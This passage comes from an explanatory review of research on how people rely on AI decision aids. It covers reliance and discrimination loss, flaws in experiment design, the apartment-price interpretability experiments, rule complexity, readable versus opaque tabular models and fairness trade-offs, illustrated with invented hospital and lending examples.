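An invented case shows how much the choice of measure matters. An expert and a model disagree about whether to keep or send home each of 30 patients, so exactly one of them is right each time. The model is right about 20 patients and the expert about 10. The expert makes final decisions on all 30, once without explanations and once with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
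|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Follows the model when it is wrong | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Agreement with the model | 70% | 90% |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 90% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 10% |
| Right decisions | 19 | 19 |

The explanations added three right decisions where the model was right and lost three where it was wrong, so the total did not change. A developer who measured only agreement would still report a large success. The expert would have done better by always following the model, which gives 20 right decisions. The explanations also removed whatever ability the expert had to tell good advice from bad. The expert followed 75% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice without explanations, but 90% of both with them. Overriding the model for three patients chosen at random would have worked as well.

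If a model is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise a score for appropriate reliance, even if they get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often participants followed right advice was not measurably different from their effect on how often participants followed wrong advice, and the paper cautions against concluding that the explanations helped people tell the two apart.

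### The ideal decision-maker

The expert made 19 right decisions and the model alone made 20, which suggests that the expert followed the model too little. But with explanations, nine of the expert's 11 mistakes came from following the model when it was wrong, which suggests that the expert followed it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions like this because it judges each decision by how it turned out. They instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, knows how often the expert and the model are right in each kind of case, and always follows whichever is more likely to be right.

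How often the ideal decision-maker would follow the model depends on how well the information distinguishes the model's mistakes from its correct predictions. If it doesn't distinguish them at all, the best policy is to follow the model for all 30 patients and get 20 right. Suppose six of the ten mistakes have a visible cause, such as a mistyped laboratory value, while the other four look just like correct predictions. The ideal decision-maker would then override those six and follow the model for the other 24 patients, or 80% of the time, and get 26 right. By that standard, the expert followed the model too rarely without explanations (70%) and too often with them (90%).

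In both conditions the expert got seven fewer decisions right than the ideal. Guo and colleagues divide such a shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from overriding it in the wrong cases. To separate them, they calculate the best score that anyone could expect while following the model exactly as often as the expert did. Here that score is 24 without explanations and 23 with them:

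| Right decisions lost | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance loss | 26 − 24 = 2 | 26 − 23 = 3 |
| Discrimination loss | 24 − 19 = 5 | 23 − 19 = 4 |

With explanations, the expert's choice of which decisions to override was no better than chance, so the smaller discrimination loss doesn't mean that the expert became more discerning. An expert who overrides the model only three times has fewer opportunities to pick the wrong patient. To make experiments easier to compare, Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the largest possible gain from combining expert and model, which is six decisions here (26 minus the model's 20).

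The two kinds of loss may need different remedies. An expert who misjudges how good the model is overall might need only its accuracy figures. One who knows the figures but overrides the model in the wrong cases might need a better display or a reason to look more carefully. The hard part in practice is estimating how much an expert can tell from a case about the model's chance of being right. The invented example assumes a value for this.

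### Do participants know what counts as a good decision?

An ideal decision-maker also has to know how the researchers will score each choice. Suppose a study asks doctors to predict whether patients will be readmitted. If a doctor loses four points for a missed readmission and one for a false alarm, the best answer is "yes" whenever the risk is above 20%. If both errors lose the same number of points, the threshold is 50%. Saying "yes" for a patient with a 30% risk is therefore right under the first rule but wrong under the second. If the researchers count plain accuracy without having stated a rule, they will mark down doctors who say "yes" at lower risks out of caution.

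Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can't call decisions flawed unless participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know the options, the possible outcomes and the scoring rule, and be able to estimate how likely each outcome is from the information they are given. Of 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 (26%) met this standard in at least one condition. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged decisions by a different rule from the one they used to reward participants.

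They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study of flight bookings. Participants learn that a model predicts delays with 80% accuracy, and they see its confidence in each prediction. They don't learn how common delays are, and the confidence figure doesn't account for whether the model predicted a delay or an on-time flight. Even a perfectly rational participant could not work out from this information when to follow the model. Yet if explanations lead participants to follow more wrong predictions, the researchers may conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

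The hotel-review experiment has a related problem. The model was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that it was right about only half of them, and they gave participants no accuracy figure. Participants who assumed that the model was usually right would have overestimated its accuracy on these reviews, even though the assumption was true of the model in general.

Hullman and colleagues argue that even experts need such a briefing, because without it the study would also test whether their expectations happen to match the researchers' data. A doctor from a hospital where 11% of patients return could look biased in a study where half of them do. The researchers could tell the doctor the study's rate or, as Guo and colleagues do, record the doctor's unaided prediction first and treat it as part of the available information. Without these precautions, a randomised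 study can still show that one display led to more accurate decisions than another, but not that the people using the worse display were reasoning badly.

### Few experts, artificial cases

Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 imaging studies they reviewed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias and 31 as having a high risk, partly because they counted any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. But the samples were small, with a median of ten clinicians, compared with an average of about 309 participants in the mostly lay experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. In a study of ten doctors, one who improves by 30 percentage points raises the average by three points even if nobody else changes.

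Even in the low-risk group, the study that the review considers most rigorous had 118 participants who were not experts. It was also the only one to combine random assignment to separate groups with a sample size planned in advance.

Because few clinicians are available, researchers often test each one under every condition, which removes differences between people but introduces order effects. In another of the low-risk studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, then with explanations as well. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%, respectively. Because the explanations always came last, practice could have produced some of the small final gain, or tiredness could have hidden a larger one. Randomising the order would help, although doctors would still remember explanations they had already seen.

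Asking for a first decision can also distort what researchers want to measure. On a ward, the 60% may be on the screen before the doctor has formed an opinion. Committing to an answer first may make the doctor think harder, or become reluctant to change it. A study that shows the advice immediately is closer to ordinary practice, but it can't measure the weight of advice or either of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios.

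Most studies also use artificial vignettes (short case descriptions or stored images) with no patient waiting. A careless answer can't send a patient home too early, and participants don't have to explain their decisions to a family. Paying for correct answers encourages effort but doesn't reproduce those pressures. Only four of the imaging studies took place in real or nearly real clinical work, and their results conflict. In one, 45 emergency physicians didn't change their diagnoses when they saw an accurate model's predictions with heatmaps. Another reported significantly better diagnosis across three centres.

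Another 21 of the 51 studies (41%) collected clinicians' opinions without measuring whether explanations changed their diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues found almost no evidence about patient outcomes, and no study that followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned when to rely on the model.

### Can AI models stand in for the experts?

If clinicians are scarce, researchers could use an AI model in place of human participants. Kenny and colleagues tried this with 14 multimodal models, which can read both text and images. They adapted five published human studies and compared how the models and people ranked the alternatives, which were mostly different types of explanation. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

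Only one of the five studies used relevant experts, and the models matched its results less closely. In the original study, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a prediction model by editing its training data, each using one of three dashboards. The average correlation between the models' and the humans' rankings of the dashboards was 0.57, and two of the models scored −0.5. With only three dashboards to rank, a random order would score 0.5 or better half of the time, so 0.57 is weaker evidence of a match than it seems. Kenny and colleagues note that the differences between the human groups were small, and that the models had trouble interpreting the information and learning from feedback on earlier attempts.

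The method also failed on a text-classification task, for a different reason. The AI models were so accurate without advice that explanations could do little to help them. Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main average and used a task with tabular data to represent reliance instead. More capable models could make the problem worse, because the behaviour of a model that rarely needs advice provides little evidence of how people use it.

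Running the same model many times doesn't reproduce the differences between a cautious consultant and a hurried resident either. Kenny and colleagues present their method as a complement to tests with people, and suggest using it to narrow down the candidate explanations before trying the remaining ones on participants.

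## Does a simpler model help people use its predictions well?

A hospital could try to make a readmission model easier to understand by replacing its 100 inputs with two, or by showing doctors the weights behind the score. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested both changes with laypeople in their four apartment-price experiments. They registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance, so they couldn't choose either to suit the results.

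### Two inputs or eight, visible or hidden

The first experiment had 1,250 participants and concerned apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. For ordinary apartments the two models gave the same rounded price, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

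After practising on ten apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for a new one, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. These are the average errors and distances for ten ordinary apartments:

| | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the model's price | Error in own estimate of the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
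| Eight inputs, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw two weights were much better at simulating the model than any other group, while those who saw eight were the worst, behind even those who saw none. The researchers hadn't planned the second comparison, but the result held up when they repeated the experiment.

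Simplicity didn't make people follow the model more closely, although participants said they were slightly more confident in the visible two-input model than in the hidden eight-input one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because the model alone was more accurate than the people it advised. Having any model cut the average error by at least $83,000, while the choice of version made a difference of at most $16,000, or about 1% of the average price.

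New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so the second experiment divided them by ten to match typical US prices. With 750 new participants, the main results were the same. The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured the weight of advice and again found no significant difference between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. Calling the model a "human expert" made no difference either.

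A small pilot for the third experiment suggested a different benefit of the visible two-input model. Participants who used it began to make estimates close to the model's before seeing its prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the participants had learned the weights, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Doctors might learn from a points score in the same way, but they would learn its mistakes too.

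### Why people missed the large mistakes

The bathroom weight also led the model to greatly overprice an apartment the researchers had invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's price than those who couldn't. They also made larger errors on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, where participants without a model did best.

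The researchers had expected the opposite, because the screen showed the weight that caused the mistake. The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. This may have made them look more closely at each apartment.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, could also explain the difference. In the first two experiments, participants' guesses of the price the model would predict stayed on the screen while they made their own estimates. The model's price was far too high, and participants who could see the weights guessed it accurately, so they had a high number in front of them. Those who couldn't see the weights assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and guessed lower.

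The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and used only the two-input model. Half of the participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which they should take into account. Their average estimates for the three-bathroom apartment were:

| | No message | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Weights visible | $1.43 million | $1.27 million |
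| Weights hidden | $1.32 million | $1.27 million |

Without the message, people who saw the weights gave estimates $110,000 higher than people who didn't. They hadn't made their own guesses first, so anchoring on those guesses can't explain the gap. The message closed the gap, which supports the researchers' view that visible weights draw attention away from the apartment.

Two weights give people little to look at, though, and nobody recorded where participants looked. People may also accept a price more readily when they can see how it adds up, and the message could have countered that tendency too. It also helped participants who couldn't see the weights.

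To use this remedy, a hospital would need to know which patients are unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a separate model to find them. Such a model might flag a rare combination of illnesses, but it would miss a mistyped laboratory value that looked normal. They also suggest asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until somebody asks for them.

### New concepts cost more time than extra rules

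A model's complexity depends on more than its number of inputs. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied rule sets, which are collections of "if these conditions hold, then this outcome" statements. The rules recommended meals or medicines for aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed on task.

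Participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or worked out whether changing one fact would change the answer. The rule sets varied in length, in how often conditions recurred and in how many new concepts they introduced. For example, a readmission model might define "frail" as "over 80 and living alone, or at least three prior admissions" and use that concept in later rules.

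Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. An extra line added about one second, and an extra item in a rule's outcome added about two. Going from one concept to five added roughly 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. The number of lines had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two settings, and repeating conditions had no significant effect in either.

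People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept's definition each time instead of using a name for it, perhaps because they didn't have to look up the definition on another line. A name like "frailty" might not slow down a doctor who already thinks in those terms, but the experiment was about aliens, so it couldn't test this.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think people dealt with harder rules by taking longer. A doctor on a busy ward may not have the extra 24 seconds, so harder rules could lead to mistakes.

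Layout matters as well as size. In a credit-scoring experiment by Huysmans and colleagues (2011), cited by Lage and colleagues, people were more accurate with decision tables than with other formats such as trees and rules. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with their outcomes, so a reader can look up a case directly. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) reports that larger models also led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers, and notes that Huysmans and colleagues did not report whether participants knew anything about lending. Tables also grow quickly. One reproducing the readmission formula for the cases discussed earlier would need 24 entries, as many as the tree had leaves.

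### Doctors who wanted longer explanations

Experts don't always want the shortest explanation. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules because they were too short. The experts preferred explanations from a naive Bayes model, which treats each input as a separate piece of evidence. These explanations listed every input with its weight, sorted into evidence for and against the conclusion.

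The doctors may have had a good reason. A learning algorithm stops adding conditions once it can tell two groups apart. A trunk is enough to identify an elephant, but someone who knows only about the trunk has a poor idea of the whole animal. Similarly, "two or more admissions" might be enough to label a patient high risk, but the doctor also wants to know whether the rest of the case fits.

Knowledge of the subject may affect how much detail people want. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a study of 100 students by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011). The students found larger models easier to understand when the data concerned labour, which they were expected to know about, and smaller models easier when it concerned contact lenses, which they were not expected to know about.

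But people can also prefer longer rules because of a mistake in reasoning. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected 1,002 judgements from online workers in the US, UK and Canada, who compared short and long rules that were about equally accurate and covered similar numbers of cases. The workers tended to find longer rules more plausible for telling whether mushrooms were poisonous (rank correlation 0.37) and for rating the quality of life in cities (0.20). Length made no measurable difference for traffic accidents and films.

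One possible cause is the conjunction fallacy, the belief that a detailed description is more probable than a less detailed one that includes it. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about social justice. When asked which was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Similarly, adding "lives alone" to a rule about readmission can make the rule sound more convincing, even though the added condition can't increase the number of patients it applies to.

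Some workers may have misread "and", which in everyday speech can join two groups, as in "friends and colleagues". When Fürnkranz and colleagues screened a new group with test questions about the word's meaning, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28.

In another experiment, workers saw how often each rule was right and how many films it covered. They favoured rules with a higher success rate, but the number of films had no measurable effect on their preferences. In one pair, the rules had success rates of 53% and 52%, based on 55 and 995 films respectively. Longer rules often fit a small number of cases very well, so readers who ignore the number of cases will tend to overrate them.

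Kononenko's doctors knew far more about their subject than these workers did, so their preference may not come from the same mistake. But a preference for longer explanations doesn't show that they improve decisions. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues (2015), in which very detailed explanations increased both trust and over-reliance. Short or absent explanations prevented over-reliance but reduced trust.

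### Readable models and black boxes in schools and housing

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues surveyed people with some experience of the field, 168 who worked in school education and 168 in property rental and leasing. The education model predicted which students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The housing model predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect.

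Each participant used one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black-box model, a random forest that combines many trees. Everyone saw how important each input was to the model overall. For the readable model, participants also saw the tree diagram or the formula, and for the black box, some also saw a SHAP explanation. For each model, participants predicted its output for one case and named the input that mattered most overall.

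On average, participants did no better with readable models than with black boxes on either task, but the specific format mattered. School workers were best at predicting the output of the black box without SHAP, and property workers at predicting the output of the black box with SHAP. Both groups were worst at naming the most important input when they had a decision tree. They often chose the input at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch, although another input ranked highest overall. Lay participants made a similar mistake in the study by Xuan and colleagues.

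Bell and colleagues blame information overload for part of this result. Participants said they were confused roughly a third of the time, and confused school workers were worse at predicting the output, except with the plain black box. But the extra information may not have caused the confusion, since people who find such tasks hard are likely to be both confused and wrong. The paper is also inconsistent about whether readable models were more confusing. The detailed results show that they were, but the discussion lists confusion among the measures that showed no difference.

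These results don't show that people understand a random forest as well as a small formula. Everyone saw a ranking of the inputs, which already answered one of the two questions. The other question had only two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. In the apartment experiments, participants had to name a price, and knowing the exact weights helps much more with that task. The question about the most important input also confused some people, who answered for the case in front of them instead of for the whole model.

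The study suggests that a ranked list of inputs can give people in the field a rough idea of what a model will predict, and that a tree or formula may add little. It can't show whether they would rely on the model appropriately, because the participants made no decisions with its help.

### A short list can be wrong

Designers can also simplify an explanation by showing only a few of the things a model uses. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, studied image classifiers that first identify concepts a person can recognise, such as "red bill", and then use them to classify the image. Sparse versions use only a few concepts for each image. Three of their models, which had to identify bird species from a list of 312 attributes, show that fewer concepts need not mean better ones:

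| Attributes used per photo | Share of these that were correct | Birds identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 18% | 59% |
| About 12 | 53% | 70% |
| About 50 | 15% | 77% |

Panousis and Marcos then showed 50 participants 30 images each, along with the concepts the model had used, and asked them to judge whether it had classified each image correctly. They averaged these judgements into a trust score for each model. Trust rose with the share of concepts that were correct (a correlation of 0.94), but it was only moderately related to sparsity. These correlations are based on averages for whole models, so they would probably be weaker for individual judgements.

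Participants also tended to trust the more accurate models less. This may be because the model that identified the most birds also gave the highest share of wrong attributes, as the table shows. A doctor might likewise reject a good readmission prediction because the reasons shown don't match the patient. This could be sensible caution about a model that works for the wrong reasons, or it could be under-reliance.

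### Where simplicity is worth having

The case for a small model with visible weights is strongest when people need to work out what it will predict. A doctor who has to calculate a score by hand, or explain the calculation to a patient, needs a model with few inputs and familiar concepts. Visible weights also help engineers look for faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed how much each bathroom added to their model's predicted price, and used this to design apartments that the model would misprice.

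Simplicity is much less promising as a way to help people judge when to rely on a model. In the apartment experiments, it didn't make people follow good predictions more closely, and showing them the model's weights often made bad predictions harder to catch. The participants were laypeople, and a doctor might recognise an unusual patient sooner than they recognised an unusual apartment. But a hospital that wants doctors to catch a model's mistakes should test the doctors on cases the model gets wrong, rather than assume that a simpler model will be enough.

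## What does simplicity cost in accuracy and fairness?

A hospital that replaces a 100-input readmission model with a points score may lose accuracy, and Bell and colleagues' survey of school and property workers suggests it may not gain much understanding in return. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that the loss of accuracy is often small or absent for tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a meaningful input such as age. If she is right, designers seldom need an opaque model for such data. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) restates her other argument, that post-hoc explanations may have low fidelity and readable models are therefore often preferable for high-stakes decisions.

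The opposing argument is that a designer who considers only readable models is choosing from a smaller set, so the best of them can't fit the training data better than the best model of any kind. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how fairness, interpretability and privacy affect one another, reports this argument, which covers only the training data. A simple model may do better on new patients because it has learned fewer accidental patterns, but some real patterns are too complicated for simple models. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs.

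### Readable models against the best opaque ones

Earlier comparisons mostly supported Rudin's position. INSEAD Knowledge's 2023 article *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a study of nearly 100 classification datasets. On almost 70% of them, a readable model could replace an opaque one without losing accuracy. The researchers still expected opaque models to do better with images, audio and video.

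Since then the opaque models have improved. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its developers train in advance on a very large number of datasets, many of them artificial. A hospital can give it a table of past patients and get predictions for new ones without training a model of its own. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a public leaderboard that compares such models with older methods on 51 datasets, which they picked by hand from 1,053. It uses Elo ratings, as chess does, and a lead of 400 points means that a model should win about 10 of every 11 comparisons. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a web page that tracks the leaderboard, listed these ratings in June 2026:

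| | Type | Rating | Chance that TabPFN-3 does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 1673 | – |
| LightGBM | Many combined trees | 1433 | 80% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive model | 1272 | 91% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Weighted sum | 962 | 98% |

Going by Elo ratings, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the strongest readable model here, should lose to the foundation model on about nine datasets in ten. But Elo ratings count wins and ignore their size. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage of foundation models over combined trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. Results on medical data are mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 on a diabetes dataset and XGBoost, another method that combines trees, scored 0.828, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in either score. On two intensive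 care datasets, XGBoost led by about 0.03. The comparisons from both papers are between opaque models, so they don't show how far behind an EBM would have been.

The leaderboard may also overstate how well every model on it would perform in a hospital. Erickson and colleagues left out data that change over time, and a hospital's patients and treatments change.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods with one another on 216 datasets. EBMs did best overall. For numerical predictions, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, clearly beat linear models. For yes-or-no predictions, EBMs had only a slight lead, naive Bayes did badly, and the rest were too close to rank. No dataset property the researchers measured, such as size or number of inputs, reliably predicted which classifier would do best. A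 hospital would therefore have to try several, and could let its doctors choose if a small tree did as well as an additive model. A method that searches for the smallest trees took about 100 times as long to train as an ordinary tree, for similar accuracy.

The EBM is the strongest model designed to be readable, but whether people can read it is debatable. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the curves and surfaces an EBM learns are often too jagged for a practitioner to interpret or check against knowledge of the field. Koike's alternative allows only one smooth, lopsided bell shape for each pair of inputs. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) also notes that additive models can look very different and still predict about equally well, so a designer may be able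 to choose smoother curves with little loss of accuracy.

Rudin's claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. Readable models are often nearly as accurate as the best opaque ones on tabular data, but since foundation models arrived they have seldom been the most accurate. It still makes sense to follow INSEAD Knowledge's advice to build a readable model first and switch to an opaque one only if the opaque one does noticeably better on the organisation's own data.

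### From an equation to a tally

Even a readable model can be too long to read. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with a loan-default model that multiplies 42 inputs together, each raised to its own power:

z = α × x₁^β₁ × x₂^β₂ × … × x₄₂^β₄₂

A standard formula then turns z into a probability. When α is positive, an input with a positive power raises the risk and one with a negative power lowers it. The researchers simplified this equation in four ways:

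- The pruned equation keeps only the inputs with the largest powers, seven in the version they showed to people.
- The directional rule also replaces every power with +1 or −1, so that all the remaining inputs count equally.
- The scorecard turns each remaining input into a yes-or-no condition, such as "total payment is low", and gives it one to five points.
- The tally counts how many of those conditions hold.

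They did the same for three other financial datasets. Because defaults and frauds are rare, they measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve. The area is large when a model finds most of the defaults or frauds without flagging many other cases. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of defaults or frauds in the data.

| | Random | Full | Pruned | Directional | Scorecard | Tally |
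|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| Account fraud | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
| Credit-card default | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
| Card fraud | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Dropping inputs barely reduced accuracy. Ignoring the size of the powers made little difference on three datasets but reduced accuracy a lot on the fourth. The large losses came from turning amounts into yes-or-no conditions. But Lumadjeng and colleagues split every input at its median, so that half of all borrowers count as "high", and they didn't look for better cut-offs. Methods that search for the best points score could lose much less accuracy.

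Fidelity, the rank correlation between each simplified version's scores and the full equation's, fell faster than accuracy. For credit-card default, the directional rule was as accurate as the full equation, but its fidelity was only 0.744. A bank could use the rule to make decisions, but it would be wrong to present the rule as an explanation of decisions the full equation had made.

Calibration barely changed. After the researchers converted each version's scores into probabilities, the average gap between predicted and actual rates was at most 0.016, even for the nearly useless card-fraud tally. But a model that gave every borrower the average risk would also pass this test.

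Lumadjeng and colleagues also showed 36 people four simplified versions of two models, without accuracy figures. For every version, at least 92% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. Participants rated the three simpler versions easier to understand than the pruned equation. When asked which version they would use in practice, the 14 respondents with a finance or risk background chose the directional rule 57% of the time and a scorecard or tally 29% of the time. The 20 AI researchers preferred a scorecard or tally, choosing one 72% of the time and the directional rule 18% of the time.

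The finance group's percentages rest on only 28 choices, two per person, and nobody made a lending decision. The directional rule was also less simple than it looked. People read that default is likely when interest received is "high" and total payment is "low", but the wording, unlike the scorecard, doesn't cover cases where only one condition holds. Several of the loan inputs describe repayments, so a bank could use this model to monitor existing loans but not to assess a new applicant.

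### How to estimate a model's bias

A model can lose little accuracy overall and still become worse for one group. To check, an analyst compares groups A and B on several measures. Here Y = 1 means that the event happens, such as a readmission, and Ŷ = 1 means that the model flags the case:

- selection-rate gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | B)
- miss-rate gap = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A) − P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, B)
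- false-alarm gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, B)
- calibration gap at score s = P(Y = 1 | s, A) − P(Y = 1 | s, B)

In the usual terminology, given by Ferry and colleagues, a model satisfies statistical parity if it has no selection-rate gap, equal opportunity if it has no miss-rate gap, and equalised odds if it has neither a miss-rate gap nor a false-alarm gap.

In general, these gaps can't all be zero. Suppose 20% of the patients in group A return to hospital and 10% of those in group B, and that the model is equally good at finding readmissions in both groups. Suppose also that a flag means the same in both, namely a 50% chance of readmission:

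| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients readmitted | 200 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Readmissions the model flags | 150 of 200 (75%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| Flags that are right | 150 of 300 (50%) | 75 of 150 (50%) |
| Patients flagged | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
| False alarms among patients who stay out | 150 of 800 (19%) | 75 of 900 (8%) |

A healthy patient in group A is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm. The designer can't remove this gap without creating another, because the four quantities obey an identity:

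false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the share of the group that returns and v is the share of flags that are correct. If two groups have the same v and miss rate but different values of p, their false-alarm rates must differ, unless the model raises no false alarms or finds no cases. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) cites several papers on such conflicts between fairness measures.

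A single measure can therefore mislead. *TabTune* reports selection-rate gaps of about 0.28 to 0.30 for foundation models and treats them as a sign of balanced performance. A gap of that size means the model gives one group a positive prediction 28 to 30 percentage points more often than the other. It could reflect a real difference in outcomes or a serious bias, and the selection rates alone can't show which.

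### How sure is the estimate?

Suppose a model misses 200 of 1,000 true cases in one group and 15 of 50 in another. The miss rates are 20% and 30%, so the estimated gap is 10 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.066

An approximate 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from −3 to 23 points, so the model may treat the two groups alike or may miss far more cases in the smaller one. A report of "no significant difference" would be accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model is fair.

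Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 50 cases, so collecting more data on the larger group would hardly help. If the model had missed 150 of 500 readmissions in the smaller group, the interval would run from about 5 to 15 points. But if one patient in ten returns to hospital, a single hospital would need about 5,000 patients from that group to observe 500 readmissions, which may take years.

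The interval also accounts only for sampling error. If patients in one group more often return to another hospital whose records the analyst doesn't have, the estimate will be wrong however many patients it includes. An analyst who checks 20 groups should expect about one interval to exclude zero by chance, even if the model treats them all alike.

### When a simpler rule is both less accurate and less fair

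Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, under certain conditions, a simple rule for ranking people is both less accurate and less fair than some more complex rule. Designers usually expect to give up accuracy for simplicity, but perhaps to gain fairness.

In their model, an organisation uses a rule to rank applicants and accepts those at the top. A rule is efficient if the people it accepts perform well, and equitable if many of them come from a disadvantaged group. Simplifying a rule means putting applicants who differ into the same cell and giving all of them the cell's average score. This happens when a designer drops an input, or when a decision tree sends different people to the same leaf.

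In a hypothetical example, a lender has money for 10 loans and 20 applicants, 10 from a richer district and 10 from a poorer one. Apart from where they live, the applicants differ only in their payment records. Eight of the 10 from the richer district have a good record, compared with four of the 10 from the poorer one. Applicants with a good record have a 90% chance of repaying and the others have a 60% chance, whichever district they live in, so a lender who sees the records learns nothing more about repayment from the address.

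Now the lender simplifies the rule by dropping the payment record. An average applicant from the richer district has an 84% chance of repaying, compared with 72% for one from the poorer district. The address has become informative, and a lender who cares only about repayment has a reason to use it. These are the average results of four possible rules:

| Rule | Loans to the poorer district | Loans repaid |
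|---|---|---|
| Good records first, ties at random | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| Ignore records, choose at random | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| Ignore records, richer district first | 0 | 8.4 |
| Good records from the poorer district first, then everyone else at random | 6.3 | 8.1 |

The change from the second rule to the third illustrates one of the two theorems. Adding group membership back to a simplified rule that ignores it makes the rule more efficient and less equitable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in US laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after such laws took effect. One explanation is that employers who could no longer see criminal records relied more on race.

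The fourth rule illustrates the other theorem, because it does better than the second on both measures. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every simple rule, another rule does at least as well on both measures however many people the organisation accepts, and better on both for at least one number of acceptances.

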